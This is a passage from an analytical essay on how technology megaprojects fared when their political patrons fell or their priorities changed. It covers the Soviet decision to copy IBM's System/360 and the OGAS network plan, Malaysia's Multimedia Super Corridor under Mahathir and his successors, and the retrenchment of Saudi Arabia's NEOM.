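In 1967 the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use and the United States had more than 40,000, according to party files cited in *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024). Keldysh, by then president of the Academy, reported that American factories made 22 times as many computers as Soviet ones, with 65 times the total computing power.

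Soviet models were also incompatible, so a program written for one often wouldn't run on another. The American company IBM had addressed this problem in 1964 when it announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that all ran the same programs. Specialists and officials sent the party leadership proposals to concentrate on Soviet designs, copy the best foreign machines, or buy licences with full documentation and software. The leadership chose the radio industry ministry's plan to draw on foreign experience and build a family of compatible computers called Ryad ("row"), later the Unified System, or ES.

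Copying IBM machines was attractive because of their software. A program is a list of coded instructions, so a Soviet machine that obeyed exactly the same codes as an IBM machine could run programs that IBM and its customers had spent years writing. Some of those programs would stop working if designers improved the codes, so they had to copy them exactly or give up much of the benefit.

V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project in 1967 and favoured the IBM pattern, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country would seriously attempt software on that scale. Malinovsky disagrees and points to Bashir Rameev's Ural computers, a compatible Soviet family whose operating system a state commission had praised. But he concedes that the Urals had few programs.

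### A decree and the money behind it

On 30 December 1967 Kosygin signed a secret decree on computers. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, treats it as the moment when the Soviet Union gave up its own computer research to import foreign technology. But Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), who read the full text after the archive opened it, report in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* that it planned to expand domestic production. Annual output of computing equipment was to rise from 432 million roubles in 1968 to 758 million in 1970 and 2.1 billion in 1975. Factories were to make 4,291 computers in the first three years, mostly existing Soviet models such as the BESM, Ural and Minsk. The decree also provided for new plants in more than twenty towns and for talks on foreign licences.

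So the leadership meant to expand Soviet production and copy IBM at the same time. But Bodrova and colleagues think the copying gradually displaced Soviet designs, which could not compete.

Cappiello also offers an explanation that has little to do with Soviet politics. In 1967 Western governments relaxed their export controls enough to license some simple computer production lines to Eastern Europe, and the Soviet government made its decision within months. The change may well have made licences more attractive, but the 1966 plan already included a study of the Ryad family, and in January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn had stressed the need to reproduce a foreign pattern exactly. The Soviet government also copied IBM, whose machines the US government still refused to let it buy.

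The ministries were supposed to make 24,300 computers between 1968 and 1975 and to build 40 new plants, but the money soon fell short. In June 1969 a senior party official told Ustinov that the state had cut funding to little more than a third of what it had promised. In 1968 builders finished 90,000 square metres of floor space instead of 126,000. The instrument-making minister, Konstantin Rudnev, had expected an extra 68 million roubles for construction in 1969 and 1970 but had received 12 million by September 1969. Kosygin's signature did little to get these factories built, just as Stalin's had done little to get the BESM its memory.

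### IBM or the British

Officials kept arguing about which foreign machine to copy until December 1969, when Valery Kalmykov, the minister for the radio industry, held a meeting to decide. Malinovsky prints Rameev's notes from the meeting. The table also includes the purely Soviet design that Rameev and the Kiev mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed in 1967.

| Option | Backers | Arguments for | Arguments against |
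|---|---|---|---|
| New Soviet family | Glushkov and Rameev (1967) | Ural experience; System/360 would be out of date in the 1970s | Few existing programs |
| Partnership with the British firm ICL | Lebedev, Rameev, Dorodnitsyn and Kalmykov's deputy, Mikhail Sulim | Full documentation, training and joint work on the next generation | Delay of one to two years; cost in foreign currency |
| Copy of System/360, made with East Germany | Sergei Krutovskikh, the chief designer, and most of his team | Largest stock of software; much design work already done | No help from IBM; about 2,200 person-years to master its operating system |

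Krutovskikh's side had a sound argument that switching to ICL would waste money already spent, because his engineers had finished design documents for 7,000 units and would have had to redo much of that work. Keldysh wanted to work with the British only on the next generation of computers, and Kalmykov ended the discussion by saying they should ask the East Germans for more help. Sulim resigned as deputy minister in protest, and Rameev asked to leave the project.

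*How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) concludes from declassified files that the leadership recognised a growing lag, that ministries put their own interests first, and that the authorities ignored the options leading scientists proposed. The lag is beyond dispute, but the scientists disagreed among themselves. The authorities overruled Lebedev, Glushkov and Rameev, but the scientists who favoured the winning option included Keldysh and Mikhail Shura-Bura, a leading programmer who preferred IBM's software. The ministry was also divided, since its own deputy minister led the opposing side.

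By the end, the argument was also narrower than it sounds. Levin says the ICL and IBM systems were so similar that the choice between them hardly mattered, and that the talks with ICL failed partly because the government didn't provide the foreign currency in time. But the British also offered people to explain their system, which IBM could not do. Soviet engineers later struggled with maintenance and software, so this difference probably mattered more than Levin allows.

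Khrushchev would probably have changed little here had he stayed in power. He liked to pick designers himself and might have picked Rameev, but the lag, the shortage of software and East Germany's commitment to IBM's design would have been the same. Malinovsky also blames Khrushchev for moving Lebedev's institute from the Academy to the radio industry, which put Lebedev under the people who later overruled him.

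### What the copies delivered

Factories began making the Ryad computers in 1972. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) judged that following IBM's design had spared Soviet and East European designers many risks, but that weak component supply, maintenance and software held the computers back. Compatibility with IBM software was uneven. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on the East German model, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on one of the Soviet models. The report estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s and projected that the gap would widen to roughly fifteen years by the late 1980s.

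Rameev later compared each model with its nearest IBM equivalent by speed. Most of the new Soviet models entered production one to seven years after the IBM machine, and the gap did not grow steadily. But users kept old computers for a long time. Of the 13,613 general-purpose computers in the country at the start of 1989, a quarter were of a type that Rameev matched to an IBM model from 1965, and only 43 matched IBM's technology of 1980. So the CIA forecast was too pessimistic about the best Soviet computers but about right for the ones many people used.

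Judging by the 1989 total, production also seems to have fallen far short of the decree, which called for factories to make 24,300 computers by 1975. The comparison is rough because the target included machines for controlling industrial processes, and users had scrapped many older computers by 1989.

Nobody can say whether ICL's system would have done better. Sulim still believed decades later that the country had chosen the wrong path. Levin replies that the European firms themselves fell further behind IBM, so a partnership with them might have turned out just as badly.

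### Glushkov's network

An early plan for a national computer network failed under Khrushchev. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who ran the Defence Ministry's computer centre, wrote to Khrushchev about the need for more computers, and the leadership approved a plan to speed up production. That autumn Kitov proposed a single network for both the army and the civilian economy. His report criticised the Defence Ministry, and after a commission under Marshal Rokossovsky reviewed it, Kitov lost his job and party membership.

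Glushkov, who ran the cybernetics institute in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 with the support of Kosygin, then a deputy premier. By mid-1964 he had a design with a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and about 20,000 local points, all exchanging data by telephone line. The network, which became known by its Russian initials, OGAS, would let officials call up figures directly from any point in it, without waiting for reports from the Central Statistical Administration. The administration's head, Starovsky, objected that Lenin had founded the office and that it was doing its job well.

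When Khrushchev fell in October 1964, Kosygin, who had commissioned the network, became head of government, much as Habibie later would in Indonesia. But in November the government gave the plan to the statistics office to rework. Its staff spent two years counting documents in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, in Central Asia, and concluded that computers doing 2,000 operations a second, the speed of the Strela computer, would be enough. A commission rejected this. The planning agency, Gosplan, then took over and by 1968 had proposed that each ministry build its own system instead.

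Kosygin's power had just grown, but he seems to have lost interest in the project because of its price. Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and told Kosygin that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Meanwhile, economists were offering Kosygin a reform of industrial management that, in Glushkov's bitter account, cost only the paper for the decree.

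News of the American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, revived the plan in 1969. Glushkov now wanted a state committee powerful enough to deal with the ministries. The Politburo discussed this on 30 September 1970, while Brezhnev and Kosygin were away. According to Glushkov, Finance Minister Vasily Garbuzov described a poultry farm where a computer played music to the hens, and he suggested automating all the poultry farms first. The Politburo created only a research institute and a computing department within the existing science committee. Officials redirected the plan, keeping the idea of computing centres but dropping the economic models the centres were meant to run.

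Garbuzov may have been protecting his ministry's power, but he also had good reason to object to the cost. Glushkov wanted 5 billion roubles in the first five years, almost three times the planned value of all the computing equipment the country was to make from 1968 to 1970. He also planned 20,000 local points, more than thirteen times the number of computers in use in 1967. Even if no ministry had opposed it, OGAS would have started late and small.

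In Glushkov's own account, Kosygin was the sponsor and Khrushchev played no part, so Khrushchev's fall did not remove a known backer. Kitov's dismissal suggests that a ministry could block a network while Khrushchev was in office.

### Patron or ministries

The case that Khrushchev's fall mattered depends largely on how his successors reorganized the economy. He had put factories under regional councils and left research to state committees. In 1965 the new leaders brought back industrial ministries, and two of them took control of all the computer laboratories. The radio industry ministry could then decide the future of large computers largely on its own. The change may also have hurt OGAS, because Glushkov had designed the network around regions, and each restored ministry preferred a system for its own industry.

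The new leaders also gave designers no one to appeal to. Glushkov complained that the rocket and bomb programmes each had a Politburo member who could settle problems at once, while computing had nobody. Staros had won Khrushchev's approval for a city in 1962, within months of his first letter, whereas Glushkov spent eight years going from one commission to the next.

But the ministries had already beaten designers in 1952 and 1959, and many of the same officials ran the industry before and after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. Shokin already headed electronics and Kalmykov already headed radio under Khrushchev. The ministries created in 1965 gave these officials more control over the factories but hardly changed what they wanted. Khrushchev also helped mostly designers who could show him a working device, as Staros did. Glushkov had only a plan, and its benefits would have appeared years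 later in other organizations' accounts.

Rivalry between ministries better explains what happened to the projects, while the loss of a patron better explains what happened to Staros himself. Zelenograd and the Unified System each had a minister's support, and both went ahead after Khrushchev fell. OGAS would have taken authority from several ministries, and none backed it. In Hertog's explanation of Gulf companies, rulers shield a firm from the ministries, whereas in Moscow a project was safer if it belonged to a ministry. Money limited how much even a favoured ministry could build.

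### Gaps in the files

The text of the 1967 decree is now open, but Bodrova and colleagues report that officials' preparatory papers are still closed. Those papers might show who insisted on the IBM pattern and whether anyone estimated the cost of the alternatives.

The case against the finance and statistics officials is also less secure than it looks. Bodrova and Kalinov name the statistics office, Gosplan and Garbuzov as the main opponents of OGAS, citing Glushkov's recollections as Malinovsky published them. Glushkov dictated these in January 1982, when he was dying, about men who had defeated him. Party files confirm the date of the Politburo's decision and what it created, but the story about the hens comes from Glushkov alone.

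Staros's last letter survives as a copy in a folder found in an old sofa about thirty years later. The letter shows what he asked for, but not how Khrushchev would have answered.

Glushkov said that officials removed the economic part of his 1964 plan for OGAS, classified it as top secret and burned it, and that his institute was not allowed to keep a copy. Without that part, historians probably cannot determine whether OGAS would have worked if the ministries had not blocked it.

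## What a patron's retirement changed: Malaysia's Multimedia Super Corridor

Stalin's death and Khrushchev's fall surprised most officials, but Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister from 1981, announced his retirement sixteen months before handing over to his deputy, Abdullah Badawi, on 31 October 2003. Mahathir had launched the Multimedia Super Corridor (MSC), a technology zone, in 1996. The two men belonged to the same party and there was no economic crisis that month, so the handover comes fairly close to a change of patron with little else changing. The government also counted the corridor's companies and jobs, so researchers can check those figures for a break that would suggest the patron mattered.

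### A zone, a town and a list of promises

The corridor was a strip of land 15 kilometres wide and 50 long, running south from the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur to a new international airport. It included Putrajaya, the new federal capital, and Cyberjaya, a new town for technology companies that Mahathir launched in May 1997 on a hill among rubber and oil palm plantations. Business Today's *Malaysia launches futuristic multimedia city* gives Cyberjaya's planned size as 7,000 hectares and its eventual population as 240,000.

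Companies applied to a new state agency, the Multimedia Development Corporation, for "MSC status". Approved companies could be wholly foreign-owned, hire as many skilled foreigners as they liked and raise capital abroad. They paid no income tax for up to ten years, or took a 100 percent investment tax allowance for five years. The government also promised not to censor the internet. In return, companies had to have their premises inside the zone.

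The government also offered to be an early customer. *Information and Communications Technology*, a chapter of the five-year plan the Malaysian government published in 2001, lists seven "flagship applications", including electronic government, computerised "smart schools", remote medical consultations and an identity card that would also hold driving and health records. Companies would build these systems for Malaysia and then, the planners hoped, sell them abroad.

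Arab News' *Malaysia Plans Global Links, Expansion of MSC* (2003) lists targets for three phases: 500 companies by 2003, 250 "world-class" companies by 2010 and 500 by 2020. The 2003 target was the easiest to meet because the agency that reported the number of companies also decided which ones to approve.

### Disappointment while Mahathir was still in office

The Asian financial crisis began about a year after the launch, and Malaysia's economy shrank by 7.4 percent in 1998, according to government figures. Malaysia did not borrow from the IMF, so it avoided loan conditions like those that cut off support for Indonesia's aircraft maker. Work on the corridor continued, and by the end of 2000 it had 429 approved companies and a finished 360-kilometre fibre-optic network. The plan gives no company totals for 1997 to 1999, so it doesn't show how many investors the crisis put off.

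In February 2001 the consultancy McKinsey, which had helped draft the original blueprint, gave the agency a confidential report. It found little interest from global technology companies, too much red tape and no significant effect on the economy. When reporters asked Mahathir about it, he admitted that the corridor "has not contributed as much as expected", according to Malaysiakini's *MSC failed to help economic growth*. He also expected the American slowdown to hurt it soon.

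The agency's chairman, Othman Yeop Abdullah, replied to the critics that August. In Malaysiakini's *MSC doing better than what critics say*, he credits the corridor with 12,000 skilled jobs and sales of about 2 billion ringgit (RM). He says it had already passed its 2003 target with 541 companies, though only 474 of them were operating. The same report says the corridor had received more than RM10 billion of state money, or about $2.6 billion at the fixed exchange rate of the time. That figure seems to include Putrajaya, the administrative capital, so the technology project alone probably cost much less.

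Jason Abbott, a British academic, predicted in 2001 that the government would keep the corridor whether or not it met expectations. Malaysiakini's *MSC is here to stay, says foreign university don* cites Mahathir's record with earlier megaprojects and his determination to pay whatever it cost as the reason. Abbott was right, but the corridor outlived Mahathir's premiership by almost two decades, so Mahathir's determination can't be the whole explanation.

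In September 2003, weeks before he retired, Mahathir announced that the corridor had beaten its targets "in terms of numbers", with more than 900 companies. This is consistent with what he had said in 2001, because a zone can attract many companies and still matter little to the economy. Cyberjaya was far from finished. The Star's *930 companies get MSC status* (2003) reports that the town had 191 companies and 14,064 people that month, about 6 percent of the planned population. About 39 of those companies did not have MSC status, so only about one approved company in six was in the town Mahathir had built for them.

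### What Abdullah put first

Abdullah preferred agriculture and biotechnology. Charles Santiago, an economist quoted in *M'sia in search of competitive edge* (2006), called this a clear departure from Mahathir's strategy. Abdullah's five-year plan for 2006–10 set aside RM2 billion for biotechnology, according to The Star's *9MP* (2006). He also wanted his own corridors, development regions for farming, energy, education and tourism as much as for technology. By 2008 there were five. fDi Intelligence's *Incumbent growth* puts them at the top of his government's agenda, with about $34 billion earmarked for the east coast alone.

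The Multimedia Development Corporation lost standing. Asohan (2014), in *Incoming MDeC CEO will have many challenges*, writes that the government moved it from the Prime Minister's Department, where it began, to the science ministry. He also mentions internal politicking and accusations of dishonesty in approving companies. As prime minister, Mahathir had chaired the corridor's international advisory panel, so officials who obstructed the project risked annoying him. In June 2006, the communications minister's office told the BBC that the internet was not his responsibility, according to Kent (2006), in *Reviving Malaysia's hi-tech dreams*.

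A new chief executive, Badlisham Ghazali, took over in January 2006 and replaced some of the management. In April Abdullah renamed the corridor "MSC Malaysia", which The Star reported as an effort to revitalise it as a national initiative. But Asohan (2012) writes in *Digital Malaysia* that Abdullah thought the corridor too much his predecessor's brainchild and wanted to put his own mark on it. If so, renaming it let him claim some of the credit without paying for a new project.

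Mahathir announced the extension to other towns before Abdullah's government carried it out. In September 2001 Mahathir refused to give MSC status to companies outside the strip, as Malaysiakini's *MSC status only for companies in Msias silicon city* reports, but two years later he said the government would set up centres in other states. Abdullah's government then gave cybercity status to Bayan Lepas in Penang and the Kulim technology park in Kedah, and planned further centres in Perak, Melaka, Johor and Sarawak. Rents were also a reason for the extension. Most of the companies were small, and a regional study from ERIA, an economic research institute, found that they could not afford the corridor's high rents.

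### Whether he starved it

Asohan says many technology programmes floundered under Abdullah, but the budgets suggest that the cause was not a lack of money. The table compares what Mahathir's government planned to spend on the four main flagship applications in 2001–05, what the state spent in those years, and what Abdullah's government planned for 2006–10. The later figures come from the Malaysian government's *Mainstreaming Information and Communications Technology*, a chapter of its 2006 plan.

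| RM million | Planned 2001–05 | Spent 2001–05 | Planned 2006–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic government | 435 | 538 | 573 |
| Smart schools | 401 | 364 | 170 |
| Remote medicine | 400 | 92 | 60 |
| Multipurpose identity card | 418 | 160 | 298 |
| Total for the four | 1,654 | 1,153 | 1,101 |

The state spent about 70 percent of what Mahathir's planners had allotted, and the shortfall was nearly all in medicine and the identity card. Mahathir was in office for 34 of those 60 months, so Abdullah was not solely responsible for it. A separate budget line for developing the corridor itself rose from RM321 million to RM377 million. Counting both that line and the applications, the state spent RM1.47 billion in the first period and planned to spend RM1.48 billion in the second.

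The budget for Mahathir's corridor therefore stayed level in cash terms, while Abdullah planned to raise total state spending on information technology by more than 60 percent, from RM7.9 billion to RM12.9 billion. Most of the increase was for computers for ministries and schools. The corridor's share fell from 19 to 11 percent. These figures compare actual spending in the earlier period with planned spending in the later one. Earlier plans had proved too high, so the real fall may have been larger.

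By the definitions used here, the result was redirection. The corridor was supposed to attract companies that would invent and test new products. According to the 2006 plan, cutting-edge products and content "have yet to reach expected levels". The plan turns to marketing the corridor for shared services and outsourcing, meaning the accounting, customer support and computer maintenance that multinationals move to cheaper countries. By the end of 2005, more than 50 companies doing this work provided 12,000 jobs. That was already a large share of the corridor's employment, which had totalled about 27,000 a year earlier.

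But that shift had also begun under Mahathir. In the year before he retired, the bank HSBC, the telecoms maker Ericsson and the carmaker BMW all opened regional centres in the corridor. Companies were more interested in opening offices in Malaysia than laboratories, and Abdullah's planners mostly went along with that preference.

### Looking for a break in 2003

If the corridor depended on Mahathir, its growth should have slowed more after October 2003 than after the 1998 crisis or the collapse of technology shares around 2001. The totals below come from the two plans, The Star and Malaysia's Ministry of Finance.

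| Date | Companies approved so far | New approvals per year since the row above | Foreign or jointly owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 429 | – | 36% |
| 2001 | 621 | 192 | 34% |
| September 2003 | 930 | 177 | 30% (foreign only) |
| End of 2005 | 1,421 | 218 | 27% |
| July 2007 | 1,875 | 287 | 26% |

Approvals slowed slightly after 2001 and sped up after Mahathir left. Part of the speed-up was probably relabelling. Once Bayan Lepas and Kulim had cybercity status, companies already there could get the tax exemption without moving, so the count rose without any new activity. The fall in the foreign share is harder to dismiss, because the scheme was meant to attract foreign technology companies. That fall began well before 2003 and continued at much the same pace afterwards.

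Jobs are a better test because relabelled companies are less likely to have inflated the count before the extension got going. The corridor had about 12,200 skilled jobs in 2001, 17,000 in 2002 and 24,250 at the end of 2004, so growth slowed from 40 percent in 2002 to about 19 percent a year over the next two years. The timing fits the view that patrons matter, but officials were already forecasting slower growth while Mahathir was in office, with 21,000 skilled jobs expected for 2003. Percentage growth also tends to slow as a young scheme gets larger.

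Sales followed the same pattern. The Star reported sales of RM3.6 billion for 2002, including RM620 million in exports, while Mahathir put sales at over RM4 billion. By 2012 sales had reached RM33.5 billion, according to Asohan, which is growth of roughly 25 percent a year. The 2006 plan puts mid-decade exports at RM1.57 billion, well over double the 2002 figure. None of these series shows a collapse like those in Soviet newspaper coverage or IPTN's funding.

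So the retirement had no large effect on what the government counted. It may have affected things the government didn't count, such as how quickly a ministry answered the agency's letters. Jeff Ooi, a telecoms consultant whom Kent interviewed in 2006, complained that work visas for foreigners were very hard to get, although the corridor's guarantees promised unrestricted hiring. He also blamed universities for not producing the graduates companies needed. But McKinsey had found plenty of bureaucracy while Mahathir was in charge. Badlisham cited the 1998 crisis, the technology bust and competition from other countries. Kent answered that Singapore, Thailand, India and South Korea had faced the same shocks and were pulling ahead of Malaysia.

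Politics probably helped the corridor survive. In Robinson and Torvik's model, a successor closes a project because it benefits a rival's supporters, but Abdullah had much the same supporters as Mahathir. Juego (2018), in *The Institutions of Authoritarian Neoliberalism in Malaysia*, goes further, arguing that three successive prime ministers introduced new slogans but kept roughly the same economic policy. The scheme was also cheap to keep. Its main cost was tax that companies might never have paid in Malaysia anyway, so cancelling it would have saved little, whereas a half-built canal needs construction money every month.

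### Najib's plan and Mahathir's return

Najib Razak became prime minister in 2009 and preferred "transformation programmes" to corridors. In October 2011 the government told the agency to carry out a new nationwide plan, Digital Malaysia. Najib had announced it in New York, but when the details came out in July 2012 he left the launch to a deputy minister at a small media event in a Kuala Lumpur hotel. Asohan called the plan "pretty much a political orphan". It had targets like those of Najib's main programmes, including 160,000 well-paid jobs, but lacked their budget and authority.

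Digital Malaysia's first eight projects brought in RM288 million of national income and 3,335 jobs in their first year, which is very little beside the RM33.5 billion in sales of companies with MSC status. *Badlisham leaves, having put MDeC on expected trajectory* (Singh, 2014) reports that the government then moved the projects into Najib's economic programme. Digital Malaysia received too little attention and was then mostly absorbed. Badlisham also failed to persuade the government to buy from local software companies for projects of a certain size. Such purchasing had been much of the idea behind the flagship applications, so the government seems to have quietly abandoned that idea between 1996 and 2014.

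The older scheme continued in the background. Najib's government had moved the agency again, this time to the communications ministry, and companies kept applying for the tax exemption.

In May 2018 Mahathir, aged 92, won an election against his old party and became prime minister for a second time, but his return did not revive the corridor. In 2019 the agency redefined its purpose as leading the digital economy of the whole country. This is only modest evidence that the corridor had not suffered mainly from his absence, because he governed for less than two years with a coalition of former enemies, and by 2018 little of the original corridor was left for him to rescue. Habibie's presidency in Indonesia had the same weakness as a test.

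Mahathir resigned in 2020. In July 2022 the government of Ismail Sabri Yaakob replaced MSC status with Malaysia Digital status, which companies could hold anywhere in the country. The zone no longer had any legal meaning, but the agency that ran it went on approving companies. This counts as redirection rather than cancellation, and it came almost nineteen years after Mahathir first left office.

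### What outlasted him

The agency was the most durable part of the scheme. It changed its name twice and its ministry at least twice, and is now the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC). Bernama, the state news agency, credits the scheme with 2,954 active companies and 182,538 jobs in 2019, but its account is an anniversary tribute and doesn't address how many of those jobs would have existed anyway. Critics have long thought that landlords benefited most. Asohan cites a study by an association of technology entrepreneurs, which found that property inside the designated areas was 22 to 118 percent more expensive than similar property nearby.

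Some of the legal promises lasted better than others. A company approved in Mahathir's last month could still claim its tax exemption in 2013, after Abdullah had also left office. Breaking that promise would have frightened off other investors. The promise of an uncensored internet was easier to break. Abdullah's government blocked the news site Malaysia Today for about two weeks in 2008, and Najib's blocked Sarawak Report in 2015.

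The fibre and the land are still there. In 2000 the network carried 2.5 gigabits a second on each of its main rings, which was impressive then and is within reach of a home connection now. Cyberjaya had the roads, power, cable and empty plots that data centres need. Before the present boom, Malaysia's data centres clustered in Cyberjaya and Putrajaya and mostly served local customers, according to Francis Hutchinson's *Data Centres*, published by Fulcrum. The corridor clearly influenced where they clustered, since both places had been plantations before Mahathir chose them.

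### Why the boom went to Johor

The current boom is mainly in Johor, the state next to Singapore, roughly 300 kilometres south of Cyberjaya. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using 7 percent of its electricity (Fortune, 2025), and developers crossed the border. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) found that the state's total capacity had grown a hundredfold in five years to nearly 1,600 megawatts, though most of that was still only planned. White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?* gives a later pipeline of 5.7 gigawatts, about four times the 1.4 gigawatts at which Singapore had capped its own capacity, according to The Edge Singapore.

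It is hard to credit the corridor with this growth. If Johor grew a hundredfold to 1,600 megawatts, it had only about 16 megawatts in 2019, even counting planned sites. The 2006 plan had named Johor as a place for a cybercentre, but thirteen years later the state had attracted almost nothing. The growth came when Singapore began turning projects away. If investors had wanted what the corridor promised, most of the new capacity should have gone to Cyberjaya, where the fibre and the agency had been in place for twenty years. Cyberjaya and the area around Kuala Lumpur got some of the projects Singapore turned away, but Johor got more.

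Hutchinson attributes Johor's appeal to cheap land, some of the lowest power and water prices in Southeast Asia, and good cable connections to Singapore. Customers from both the United States and China also saw Malaysia as neutral ground. Johor's government mattered too, because it had been running industrial parks for factories long before there was demand for data centres. One of its companies runs 34 parks, including the 745-acre Sedenak park, where the Chinese-linked operator Bridge Data Centres has a site.

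The new sites have a thin link to Mahathir's project, because the corridor's old agency, MDEC, helps to promote them. Sedenak's website advertises MDEC's "full support" along with its unused fibre to Singapore. Malaysia may also have gained engineers and a reputation from Cyberjaya, though nobody seems to have measured either. This legacy may have made it a little easier for developers to choose Johor over, say, the Indonesian islands across the strait, but it can't explain why they chose it when they did.

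Singapore has since lifted its moratorium, with conditions on green energy, and White & Case reports that investment in Johor remains unusually large. The moratorium started the boom, which lower costs now seem to be sustaining. Hutchinson warned in 2024 that developers were commissioning buildings without firm commitments from customers, and that the data centres needed formidable amounts of water and power. At the time, about 13 of an estimated 50 data centres in the state were running.

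## When the patron stays and the priority moves: NEOM

NEOM, a development in north-west Saudi Arabia, lost most of its planned spending while its patron stayed in power, whereas Malaysia's corridor kept roughly the same budget after its patron left office. NEOM's patron, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is prime minister and in practice runs the country. He also chairs both the company that runs NEOM and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which owns it. He faced no successor, rival or election, so something other than a loss of power must have stopped the work.

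### A city 170 kilometres long

The crown prince presented NEOM to investors in 2017 as a $500 billion metropolis with more robots than humans, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia's New Pitch to Wall Street* (2025). In January 2021 he added The Line, a city that would consist of two parallel mirrored skyscrapers running from the coast into the desert. PIF's *Saudi Arabia's NEOM to deliver urban community-of-the-future at THE LINE* describes the 2022 designs, which made it 170 kilometres long, 200 metres wide and 500 metres high. Nine million people would live on 34 square kilometres, more than nine times the density of Manhattan. The crown prince expected the first million by 2030 and the rest by 2045.

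The plan called for building The Line in 800-metre modules and finishing 20 of them, or 16 kilometres, by 2030. Each module needed about 7 million tonnes of steel, according to heise online's *Megaproject The Line has likely failed*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. The whole city would have taken just over 200 modules and about 1.5 billion tonnes of steel, roughly four fifths of annual world production.

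Nobody seems to have known what NEOM would cost. The official figure was $500 billion. According to heise online, managers told staff at the end of 2021 to expect a budget of $1.6 trillion, and an audit a few months later put the realistic figure at $4.5 trillion. The property news site Bisnow relays a Wall Street Journal story about a draft presentation that put the cost at $8.8 trillion by 2080, more than 25 times the annual Saudi budget, with $370 billion needed for the first phase by 2035. A NEOM spokeswoman said the newspaper had misread the figures but gave no others. These estimates probably cover different areas and end dates, so they don't show the growth of a single budget. But if the $370 billion figure is about right, the first phase alone would have used nearly three quarters of the $500 billion first announced for the whole project.

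### How the plan shrank

Planners first shrank the project on paper, cutting it from 20 modules to three by 2023, according to Middle East Eye's *The Line*, which summarises the Financial Times' interviews with more than 20 unnamed people. Three modules make 2.4 kilometres, the length the press reported in April 2024.

Contracts kept coming for longer. EnterpriseAM's *Shifting the gigaproject focus* puts awards for all the Saudi "gigaprojects", of which NEOM is one, at $34.6 billion in 2023 and $29.3 billion in 2024. In the first eleven months of 2025 they came to only $8.5 billion. (The same article mentions a 20 percent rise in the first eight months of 2025, which is hard to square with that total.)

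NEOM's chief executive, Nadhmi al-Nasr, left abruptly in 2024, and executives from PIF took over. His successor, Aiman al-Mudaifer, began a strategic review. In September 2025 German-language outlets reported that work on The Line had stopped. *Saudi's Mega-City "Neom The Line" Project Grinds to a Halt* (Hamberger, 2025) is a third-hand account, but the Financial Times came to the same conclusion that November. NEOM still called The Line a "strategic priority".

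The first firm evidence came from a foreign contractor. On 13 March 2026 South Korea's Hyundai E&C told its stock exchange that NEOM had cancelled its tunnel contract ten weeks earlier, on 29 December, according to MEED (2026). Hyundai's 35 percent share was worth $483 million, which puts the whole contract at about $1.4 billion. Companies are legally required to make such filings accurate, so the filing is better evidence than anything NEOM or its unnamed staff have said.

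Trojena, a planned ski resort in NEOM's mountains, won the 2029 Asian Winter Games in October 2022. In January 2026 Saudi Arabia gave up the Games, which have since moved elsewhere, according to the law firm Steptoe. In March NEOM ended the resort's steel contract with Malaysia's Eversendai and its $5 billion dam contract with Italy's Webuild, according to MEED.

Martin (2026), in *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*, reported in Semafor on 22 May that NEOM had put off further work on The Line until after 2030. Trojena and the Red Sea resorts would get no new money before then either. NEOM's target for residents in 2030, once 1.5 million and later 300,000, fell to at most 100,000. Martin's sources were anonymous and NEOM did not comment, but the contractors' filings fit the report well.

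The cuts have continued. A planned NEOM University has disappeared from official material and its president has moved to another initiative, according to Times Higher Education's *Dream of Neom U dies amid doubts over desert megacity plans* (2026). In October, two people told Reuters that the government had indefinitely shelved NEOM's 46,000-seat stadium for the 2034 football World Cup (Gulf Times, *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue*, 2026).

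### What the money bought

Saudi Arabia had spent $64 billion on NEOM by June 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *Saudi's NEOM faces $16 billion bill to cancel contracts*. That is about an eighth of the original $500 billion. Seven months earlier, the Financial Times had put spending at $50 billion or more. Both figures come from anonymous insiders, possibly some of the same ones, so the true total could be several billion higher or lower.

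The working part of NEOM is Oxagon, an industrial town with a Red Sea port. An $8.4 billion plant for green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity) is nearly finished. Sindalah, an island resort for yachts, closed soon after its launch party in 2024 and may not reopen. The design magazine Dezeen called The Line "little more than a scratch across the desert".

Cancelling work is also expensive. Martin's sources say that NEOM's budget for 2026–30 sets aside 60 billion riyals ($16 billion) to compensate contractors for terminated agreements, against 40 billion for new development. The bill could change as contractors negotiate. Contractors have publicly confirmed the terminations but not the sums, although Zawya (2026) reports that Eversendai told investors it expected fair compensation. The trade magazine ENR found that none of three contractors, with more than $6 billion of cancelled work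 between them, expected to lose money on it, which makes a large bill for NEOM more believable.

Cancellation penalties slightly change the arithmetic of sunk costs. Suppose a tunnel would cost another 10 billion to finish and be worth 5 billion, and the penalty for cancelling is 2 billion. Finishing loses 5 billion and cancelling loses 2 billion, so the manager should cancel. If the penalty were 6 billion, he should finish. A contract can therefore protect a project from its patron, but only if the penalty is large compared with the cost of the remaining work. NEOM's $16 billion in penalties is more than a third of the government's expected deficit for 2026, but it was far too small to save a first phase that might have cost hundreds of billions.

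### "Postponed" or cancelled

PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said in a speech on 15 April 2026 that "no project in Neom has been cancelled", but added, "Has anything been postponed? Yes, definitely" (Ahram Online, *Saudi investment official says Neom projects delayed, not cancelled*, 2026). He also told a television interviewer that The Line was "good to have, but it's not a must-have".

By then NEOM had cancelled at least three large contracts. His statement can still be literally true, because cancelling a contract doesn't necessarily cancel the project, and a new contractor could in principle finish the tunnels. A better test is whether the managers could resume work without a new decision if the money came back.

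| Part of NEOM | State by late 2026 | Outcome |
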